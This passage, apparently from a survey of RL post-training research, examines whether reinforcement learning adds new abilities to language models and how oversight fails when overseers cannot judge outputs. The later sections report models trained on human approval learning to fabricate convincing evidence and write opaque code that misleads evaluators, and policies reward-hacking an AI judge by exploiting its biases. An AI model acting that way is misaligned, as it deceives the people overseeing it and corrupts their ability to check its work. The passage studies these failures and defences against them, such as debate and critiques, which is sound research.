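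Most tasks given to language models have no such guarantee. For an unsolved problem, a trainer can demonstrate solutions to related problems that people have solved, or the habits of checking and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues used. Neither contains the missing solution, so the demonstrations help only if what the model learns from them transfers to the unsolved problem. The trainer can test for transfer with little effort by withholding demonstrations for some solved problems of similar difficulty and measuring whether the warm start raises the model's pass@k on them.

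## Judging whether the model gained a new ability

A model that scores higher after feedback training may only have become more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*, or it may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how often reinforcement learning produces new abilities. The answer matters most when the success rate p starts near zero. If training can only sharpen, any ability the base model lacks has to come from demonstrations, further pretraining or a stronger teacher.

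### Comparing models at small and large k

Most studies sample the base model and the trained model many times on the same problems and compare their pass@k. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at a large k is meant to measure which problems a model can solve at all. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that if pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k stays level or falls, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of samples, it has gained new abilities.

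Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate on the first from 20% to 90% and lowers it on the second from 1% to 0%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is over four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model has the higher pass@k with 11 or more attempts. In *RLVR vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues report a similar pattern in real training: accuracy improved on easier questions at the expense of the hardest ones.

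Pass@256 can fall even when the model has not completely lost an ability. If the trained model's success rate on the second problem fell to 0.1% instead of zero, its pass@256 would be 61%, still far below the base model's. With 8,192 attempts, though, both models would almost certainly solve both problems.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four models (Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested two programming models and one that answers questions about images.

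The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models fell behind as k increased. When the team trained a model itself, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

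Six algorithms gave similar results, and using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 raised pass@k only slightly. The trained model still scored below the base model when its sampling temperature was raised to match the entropy of the base model's outputs.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce all the reasoning of the trained model. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The team also found that the base model gave the trained model's outputs as high a probability per token as its own more typical outputs. But they measured this on only two problems, and it shows that the text was similar to what the base model usually writes, not how often the base model would reach the right answer.

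One comparison suggests the test can detect a real expansion. A Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues therefore argue that distillation can add new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not.

Some later results are weaker than they look. Verma trained Qwen3-14B and saw pass@1 rise by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concluded that training does not expand what a model can solve. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 samples. However, the study counted a problem as wrong based on one attempt using the most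 likely token at each step. The base model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%, so they were not good candidates for a new ability. The same study found that short training mainly improved formatting, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

A language model gives every text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible output possible. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions for which it produces at least one accepted answer within a fixed number of samples. They compare models question by question, because the average score can stay the same while the model starts solving some questions and stops solving others.

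The table gives the number of questions in each group. The team drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 elsewhere, but only 256 for OLMo 2.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
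| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. Sampling the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, but in equal numbers on average. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven to be due to sampling alone. A split of 16 to 23 could be, since one at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

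The balance also worsened as training continued. After the team had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO for 30 steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Another experiment compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning, using the same base model and dataset. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning maintained or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% vs. 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% vs. 66.9%). The fine-tuned model had the advantage of learning from solutions it had not written itself.

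Rewarding correct answers does not inevitably cause these losses. Wu and colleagues proved that for a single question with a pass/fail reward, perfect training under a KL penalty makes every correct output more likely by the same factor, so pass@k cannot fall for any k.

Real training differs from this ideal because it uses a limited number of samples and the same weights for every question. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* that updates from finite batches favour the solutions that happen to be in the batch, which can make the policy collapse onto a few solutions. So the losses are evidence about current training methods and do not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

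### Errors on answers the model never samples

In November 2026, Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, divided the errors that a model makes on single attempts into four layers:

1. errors that disappear when the model samples at a lower temperature
2. errors that disappear when it takes a majority vote over many samples
3. errors on questions where the right answer appears among the samples but is not the most common one
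4. errors on questions where the right answer never appears

The errors that GRPO removed were almost entirely in the first two layers. The third layer grew, and the fourth did not change. If a model's most common answer was wrong, training tended to make it even more common and the right answer rarer.

Fan traces this to the training objective. Let q(a) be the share of samples that give answer a, and let a* be the right answer. Pass@1 is then q(a*), which can be written as

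q(a*) = ½ [2q(a*) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The part in brackets is a form of the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how accurate a probability forecast is. The last term increases when the model concentrates probability on any one answer, whether right or wrong.

The formula alone does not prove that the objective causes the harm, because the two sums cancel. For a single question, an exact gradient step on pass@1 always makes the right answer more likely, as the proof by Wu and colleagues also implies. The growth of the third layer must therefore come from limited sampling or from training on other questions. The measurements are better evidence, but which errors fall into the fourth layer depends on the number of samples, since an answer that never appears in 100 samples may appear in 10,000. An unchanged total could also result from gains on some questions and equal losses on others.

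### The case for prolonged training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue that training can expand a model's abilities if it lasts long enough and covers unfamiliar tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Their method, ProRL, combines GRPO with a KL penalty, regular resets of the reference policy, looser clipping and DAPO's filter, which drops groups of answers with identical rewards.

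They report that on some tasks the base model never succeeded, however many times they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. They found the largest gains where the base model was weakest. They think the studies that found only sharpening concentrated on subjects such as mathematics, on which the base models had already trained heavily.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, retested these models with many more samples and corrected for a difference in formatting. The trained model had learned the expected answer format from training on the same puzzle collection, while the base model often gave answers in forms that the checker rejected.

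One task was to colour the 20 points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. The trained model solved 88% of these puzzles on the first attempt, and the base model practically none. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 29%, and with 4,096 it solved 90%. Stopping at 256 attempts would have made most of these puzzles seem beyond the base model. On another task, BoxNet, a gap remained even at 16,384 attempts, where the trained model solved 49% and the base model 35%.

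Of the 48 questions that the second version of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the argument that unfamiliar tasks leave more room for expansion. But it also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. With ProRL, the final answers became less varied even though the choice of individual tokens became less certain.

Token limits also complicate the comparison. *What Outcome RL Buys* examined problems that the base model never got right but where some of its samples ran out of tokens. These problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gains from training. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the base models solved under half of the ones that the trained models got right. The rest could reflect new abilities. Even if every such problem did, only ProRL's second version would show more than a marginal net gain in the number of problems it could solve.

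### Learning to combine known skills

A cleaner test for a new skill is to invent the skill and control what the model learns beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of text. For instance, f might reverse a string and g might double each letter, so g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". The model first learned what each function does on its own. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including pairs it had not seen combined.

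Three results suggest that the model learned a general skill. It solved problems that combined more than two functions, although it had not trained on any that long. The skill also carried over to a different task, where the model had learned the basic operations but had received no reinforcement learning on combining them. Next-token training on the same data produced neither of these results, so exposure to the data does not explain them.

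Other experiments set limits on this finding. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem chained several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The model could already do the individual calculations. If its supervised fine-tuning had included examples that chained two calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. This conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is that, without the examples, the model initially solved too few of the longer problems for reinforcement learning to improve it.

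*OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with separate problems for each skill. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. No training problem combined the skills, so the models never earned a reward for combining them. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy also stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills might not be enough for combined tasks. A trainer who wants a model to combine skills should therefore reward combinations directly, starting with short ones.

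Whether a combination of known skills counts as new is partly a matter of definition. Most mathematical proofs combine familiar steps, so excluding combinations would rule out nearly everything people learn in mathematics. But applying two functions in turn may need little more than a habit of writing down the intermediate result. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is persuasive about skills of this kind, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can supply an idea missing from the model's existing skills. *OMEGA*'s results are evidence that it can't, at least for the models it tested.

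### Guesses and tiny probabilities

Success at a large k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. With 8,192 attempts, it would solve almost every problem. Wu and colleagues used that many samples when they found the base model ahead of the first version of ProRL on AIME 2024, by 93.3% to 83.3%. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns about accidental successes on tasks with few possible answers.

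The same problem affects another of Wu and colleagues' examples, puzzles about family relationships. The base model solved 14% of the puzzles on the first attempt and all of them within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved 84% on the first attempt and 88% within 1,024. Each answer is a single word such as "aunt", so a model that tries many different words will eventually find it.

Guessing cannot explain all the losses. Yue and colleagues found that the curves also cross in programming, where a random program almost never passes all the tests. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained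 model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but on most of these problems the base model did not succeed by guessing alone.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training does encourage correct reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. Ordinary pass@k gives a base model credit for lucky guesses, so it can make the benefit of training look smaller than it is.

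A sound solution can also be too rare to be useful. If a model succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, a user with a reliable checker can find the success by sampling, but a user without one gets 1,999 wrong answers for every right one. For the second user, raising the success rate to 88% makes a useless model useful, even if the model could already produce every step of the solution. A base model gives every text some probability, so the claim that an ability was "already in the base model" means little unless it comes with a minimum success rate.

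That minimum should depend on how people will use the model. If someone can run and check 100 attempts, pass@100 is the relevant measure. If users see only one answer, pass@1 matters more, and a loss at k = 8,192 may be harmless. The loss still matters to a trainer who plans further rounds of feedback training, because those rounds would reinforce rare solutions.

### How far the results apply

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs used only mathematics or programming problems. Frontier developers train larger models on many more kinds of task. Losses were proportionally smaller in Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models than in their 1.5-billion-parameter ones, but the training methods also differed, so size may not be the reason. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many turns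 of interaction might overcome the limits they found.

According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, "only sharpening" is not a property of reinforcement learning itself. In the paper's small puzzle-playing models, successes on different rules appeared to strengthen the same underlying mechanism, so enough of them could make a rare behaviour reliable. The researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with OLMo-3-7B, but that model could not yet play whole games reliably. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. The change can be large when many tasks share one method, as on DELTA's puzzles, where success rose from 0% at pass@128 to nearly 100%.

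Each way of comparing models answers only part of the question:

| Comparison | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@k before and after | Whether coverage rose or fell at that k | Which problems changed, and whether successes were guesses |
| Gains and losses on each problem | Which problems moved into or out of reach | Whether a lost solution is gone or only rarer |
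| Reading the reasoning | Whether the model used a sound method | Whether it can use the method elsewhere |
| Invented tasks with controlled prior training | Whether training added a skill the model had not been taught | Whether the same happens with natural tasks and larger models |

### Checks for a trainer to run

The most useful test uses zero-reward prompts held out of training, because the model might just learn the answer to a training prompt. The original and trained models should get the same number of attempts, the same token limit and a prompt that explains the answer format clearly.

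The trainer needs to sample the base model again after choosing the prompts. Suppose the base model's true success rate on a prompt is 0.2%. It has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, which would put the prompt on the zero-reward list, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. Without a second sample, the trainer would credit training with successes that would have happened anyway. The evidence for a new ability is how many more prompts the trained model solves than the base model does in this second round, and how often it solves them, since one success in 256 attempts is much weaker evidence than 50.

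People should then read the successful outputs, without knowing which model wrote them, and mark the step that decided the result. They can then search the base model's failed attempts for the same step. When *What Outcome RL Buys* did this, nine of ten new steps that a human reader had confirmed already appeared in the base model's samples. Language models had proposed these steps, and the human reader rejected more than half of a random sample of the proposals, so a language model's judgement alone is not enough. If the deciding step already appeared in the base model's attempts, the trained model has probably learned to use it more reliably or to finish the solution.

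Harder variants show whether the model has learned a method that works beyond the original prompts. *OMEGA* uses three kinds: larger problems that need the same skill, problems that combine two skills, and problems for which the familiar strategy fails. If a model has learned to chain two functions, the trainer could test it on chains of four, the same chains with unfamiliar functions, and a problem that requires working backwards from the result. The base model should attempt the same variants. If the trained model succeeds only on the longer chains, that would suggest it applies the trained skill more reliably. Solving the backwards problem would be better evidence of a new strategy, provided the base model rarely solves it.

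## When overseers cannot tell which outputs are acceptable

All of these tests, and feedback training itself, need an overseer (a person or another model) who can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. An overseer who cannot do this is a separate obstacle from a model that rarely produces good outputs, and a task can have either problem, both or neither.

| | The overseer can recognise a good output | The overseer cannot reliably recognise one |
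|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes produces one | School mathematics with an answer key: training reinforces correct answers | A large program that looks finished: training reinforces sound programs and ones with hidden faults alike |
| The model almost never produces one | A formal proof of a hard theorem: the proof assistant rejects every attempt and training stalls | A long research report on an open question: training reinforces reports that only look right |

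*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks with clear criteria for success *crisp* and tasks without them *fuzzy*. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and it took new experiments and a new theory to change their minds. A trainer who has to reward a research report today can't wait for new evidence to correct a mistake like this.

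### Why the double failure is the worst case

If a model never finds a proof and the checker is accurate, the reward stays at zero, so the trainer can see that something is wrong. But if the overseer cannot recognise a good output either, the reward may rise steadily while the model learns the wrong thing.

Suppose one rollout in 10,000 is correct, one in 100 is wrong but convincing, and the overseer approves both kinds. GRPO gives an approved output the same advantage whether or not it is correct, so training reinforces convincing errors about 100 times as often as correct outputs.

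Suppose a model produces correct outputs once in 10,000 samples and convincing errors, which overseers also approve, about once in 100. Perfect training with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every approved output by the same factor, so the errors stay 100 times as common and about 1% of approved outputs are correct. Ordinary policy gradient training increases the imbalance because it favours outputs that are already common. In the simplest case, there is one correct output and one convincing error, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over obvious failures. By the time the convincing error makes up 99% of samples, the correct output has fallen to about one in a million, while the approval rate has risen from 1% to 99%.

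If a slightly better judge only mildly preferred the correct output, perfect training with a weak KL penalty would make that output as likely as the convincing error. But the policy must produce the correct output often enough for the judge to compare it with other outputs.

### What training on human approval does to the judges

A judge's error rate can change as the model learns which errors the judge misses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. One version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another used a reward model trained on the preferences of users of ChatbotArena, a public website for comparing chatbots.

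A second model, also with 7 billion parameters, wrote programs. It earned a reward if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 people could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students could run the code and had ten minutes each.

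| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They spent about as long on each output as before and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they had not become careless.

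The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its evidence was more convincing and it contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

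The only replication attempt described here casts doubt on part of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the training on questions with the general reward model. They found that the original software had cut each story to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model's input did not include the story. In their re-run, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

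Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories, switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original set-up. When they again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why training had made the original model slightly less accurate.

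They did not repeat the human evaluations or re-run the other two settings, although the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original team defends the set-up. The team argues that many training systems shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates judges who have no time to check it.

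The flaws caused the double failure in the question task. The policy usually could not work out the answer and the reward model could not check it, so the policy could only learn to sound right. The repaired version removed both limits, and accurate answers were then rewarded. The original figures are therefore poor estimates of how ordinary RLHF affects judges, but decent evidence of what can happen when a task is beyond both the model and its reward. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

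Other experiments had similar results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language studied became more common. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned reward only for changing a listener's belief. When listeners were stubborn, fabricated claims in one set of test cases rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The reward ignored truth entirely, so this is an extreme case of rewarding persuasiveness.

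### Is judging easier than producing?

How common these failures are depends partly on whether people can usually judge work they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that they can. He noted that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies assess their employees in far less time than the work takes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check.

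Leike's most relevant example is academic review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees that assessed the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it appears, because committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5% of them. Both committees can also be wrong about a paper they agree on.

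Leike also gives exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether someone else has forged it. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label lists, and many low-quality ones are sold. Code is much harder to judge if the reviewer can't run it, and an output designed to deceive may be harder to judge than an ordinary one.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such exceptions are the cases that matter. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, to whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate almost any problem to AI, but if it isn't, they will get work that is good in the ways they can check and possibly bad in the others.

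Judging an output can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. One answer is that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one. This works well against honest mistakes and borderline cases, but less well when outputs have been selected for passing inspection, because a successful deception looks clearly acceptable.

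Feedback training selects for outputs whose errors reviewers miss, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after training on human approval are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Judging outputs may therefore be easier than producing them at the start of training, but become harder as the model improves.

An overseer who cannot find every flaw in a program may still be able to confirm one that someone else points out, because that means looking in one place rather than searching the whole program. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike uses this difference to argue that models should help people judge other models' work.

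### Training on tasks that people can judge

One approach is to give feedback only on tasks that people can judge and rely on the model to apply what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. If it works, the model produces good outputs on the harder tasks more often, but the trainer still can't tell whether any particular output is good.

The evidence is mixed on whether training on easy problems helps models solve harder ones. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training only on easy problems improved results on harder ones of the same form, such as plans with five steps instead of three, with nearly every method tested. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the exception, and GRPO did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, transfer was close to zero or negative.

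*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that transfer between difficulty levels was limited in both directions and weakened as the gap grew. According to *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did not do well on hard ones. These results fit the graph search experiments, where models trained on small graphs learned a skill that large graphs also required.

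Researchers can test transfer on hard tasks whose answers they know, but they have to predict whether training will transfer to tasks that nobody can judge. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central open problem, because success on tasks that people can check may be weak evidence of success on tasks they can't.

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* does use judgements on the hard task, but from a weaker supervisor. A weak model labels the examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers check whether the student ends up better than its teacher. They often report the *performance gap recovered*:

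(result with weak supervision − baseline) ÷ (result with correct labels − baseline)

In the usual version, the baseline is the weak supervisor's own performance. A value of 0 means the student did no better than the baseline, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work by Burns and colleagues as showing that weak supervision can bring out strong abilities.

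A student can surpass its teacher if the teacher's mistakes follow no easily learned pattern, because the task is then easier to learn than the mistakes. Systematic mistakes are much more dangerous, as the arithmetic experiment with the word "python" showed. The method brings out abilities that the student already has, but noisy labels from a weak judge cannot supply a solution that the strong model never samples.

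### Critiques written by models

A critic model can point out possible flaws in an output, which a person or a weaker model then checks. Leike reports that in an early experiment on critiques, people found 50% more flaws with such help. The model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, so the gain may be partly due to evaluators not being very careful.

Critics also make errors. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier studies found that critics sometimes invent problems, and that larger models write better critiques but also produce outputs that are harder to criticise. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that training critics by reinforcement learning made their feedback more helpful for revising answers, but did not make them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training could also collapse. The paper proposes training the critic in two stages so that it learns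 both to give helpful feedback and to judge whether answers are right.

People also need to use the help well. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the internet, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to judges who know that an AI system is usually, but not always, correct.

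Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the control condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score (an average of how well it identified right and wrong answers) by 7 to 16 points with three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference with the other two.

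The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the pairs where it didn't help, the judges checked far less once they had the critic's objections, and treated those objections as statements to summarise rather than verify. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a trainer can easily measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

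In the three successful pairs, critics lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. This reduction is valuable when many outputs are correct but does little when almost none are. If the success rate is 0.1% and a critic lowers the approval rate for wrong answers from 30% to 20%, the share of approved outputs that are correct rises only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

Critiques mainly help overseers judge outputs better. The model can also use critiques to revise its outputs, but this improves them only when the critique identifies what is wrong and the model can fix it.

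### Debate

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing positions and a less capable judge decides who is right. The idea is that a false claim has a weakness somewhere and the opponent is rewarded for exposing it, so the judge only needs to follow the argument about that weakness. This fails if the opponent can't find the weakness, or if the judge still finds the false argument more persuasive.

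Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people with no expertise in the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over two claims, one true and one false, about a little-known scientific or technical development. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about it. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI system argued for one of the claims, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

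An accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two claims still makes the reward very noisy. Groups with weighted votes did better, reaching 65.3%. When similar groups discussed the answer, members in the minority gave way more often if they had been right than if they had been wrong.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues warn against assuming that a result with human judges will hold for AI judges.

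Those experiments only asked whether debate improves individual verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the verdicts to train a model. They took difficult mathematics problems with known answers but hid the answers from the training process:

1. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model, in a role called Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, in a role called Bob, writes a critique.
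3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. Training updates the model in both roles, but the judge never changes.

In the control run, which did not include Bob, the policy soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

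| Training | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The gain of 2.1 points is small. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy did not decline after its peak, because someone training a model without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

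The game needed careful balancing. In early runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the trainer restricts them.

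The Gemini policy started with an accuracy of roughly 65%, so training had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. Debate only supplies judgements of solutions, and this experiment can't show how it would work on a task where the model almost never succeeds. If Bob exposed every convincing error there, Alice would get no reward. That would still be better than rewarding the errors, which makes a run look successful, because the trainer would see that training had stalled and know to look for an easier starting task or a better base model.

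Leading AI companies may not yet rely on debate or comparable oversight methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of such a company using one in production.

### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Of these approaches, only *task decomposition* could directly supply both good samples and good judgements. A person who cannot judge a 200-page report may still be able to check one calculation or citation in it. The parts are also easier for the model to produce than the whole.

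Checking the parts one at a time saves as many attempts as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved process rewards save, under the same assumption about the checker. If each approved part has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all ten parts are right only about 60% of the time. In *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike favours, AI assistants trained on easier judgements help people with harder ones. He does not expect this to work indefinitely, but thinks it could help people supervise a large amount of alignment research.

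A formal proof can be fully checked one step at a time, because it is valid if every step is valid, but a research conclusion can be wrong even if every part of the report is right. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 cases. If they share the same blind spot, all ten will miss it half the time. An overseer who checked each test separately could not tell these two situations apart.

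Bowkis and colleagues argue that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling has a good solution to this problem. The problem may be worse for research done by AI, because agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Decomposition therefore works best for tasks whose parts can be checked separately and combined by a known rule, since for other tasks someone still has to judge the whole.

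### AI research and mathematics

A recent test of AI research shows how models can fail to produce acceptable work on tasks where the work is also hard to judge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026. Two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong method that humans had recently invented. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on this method or had internet access.

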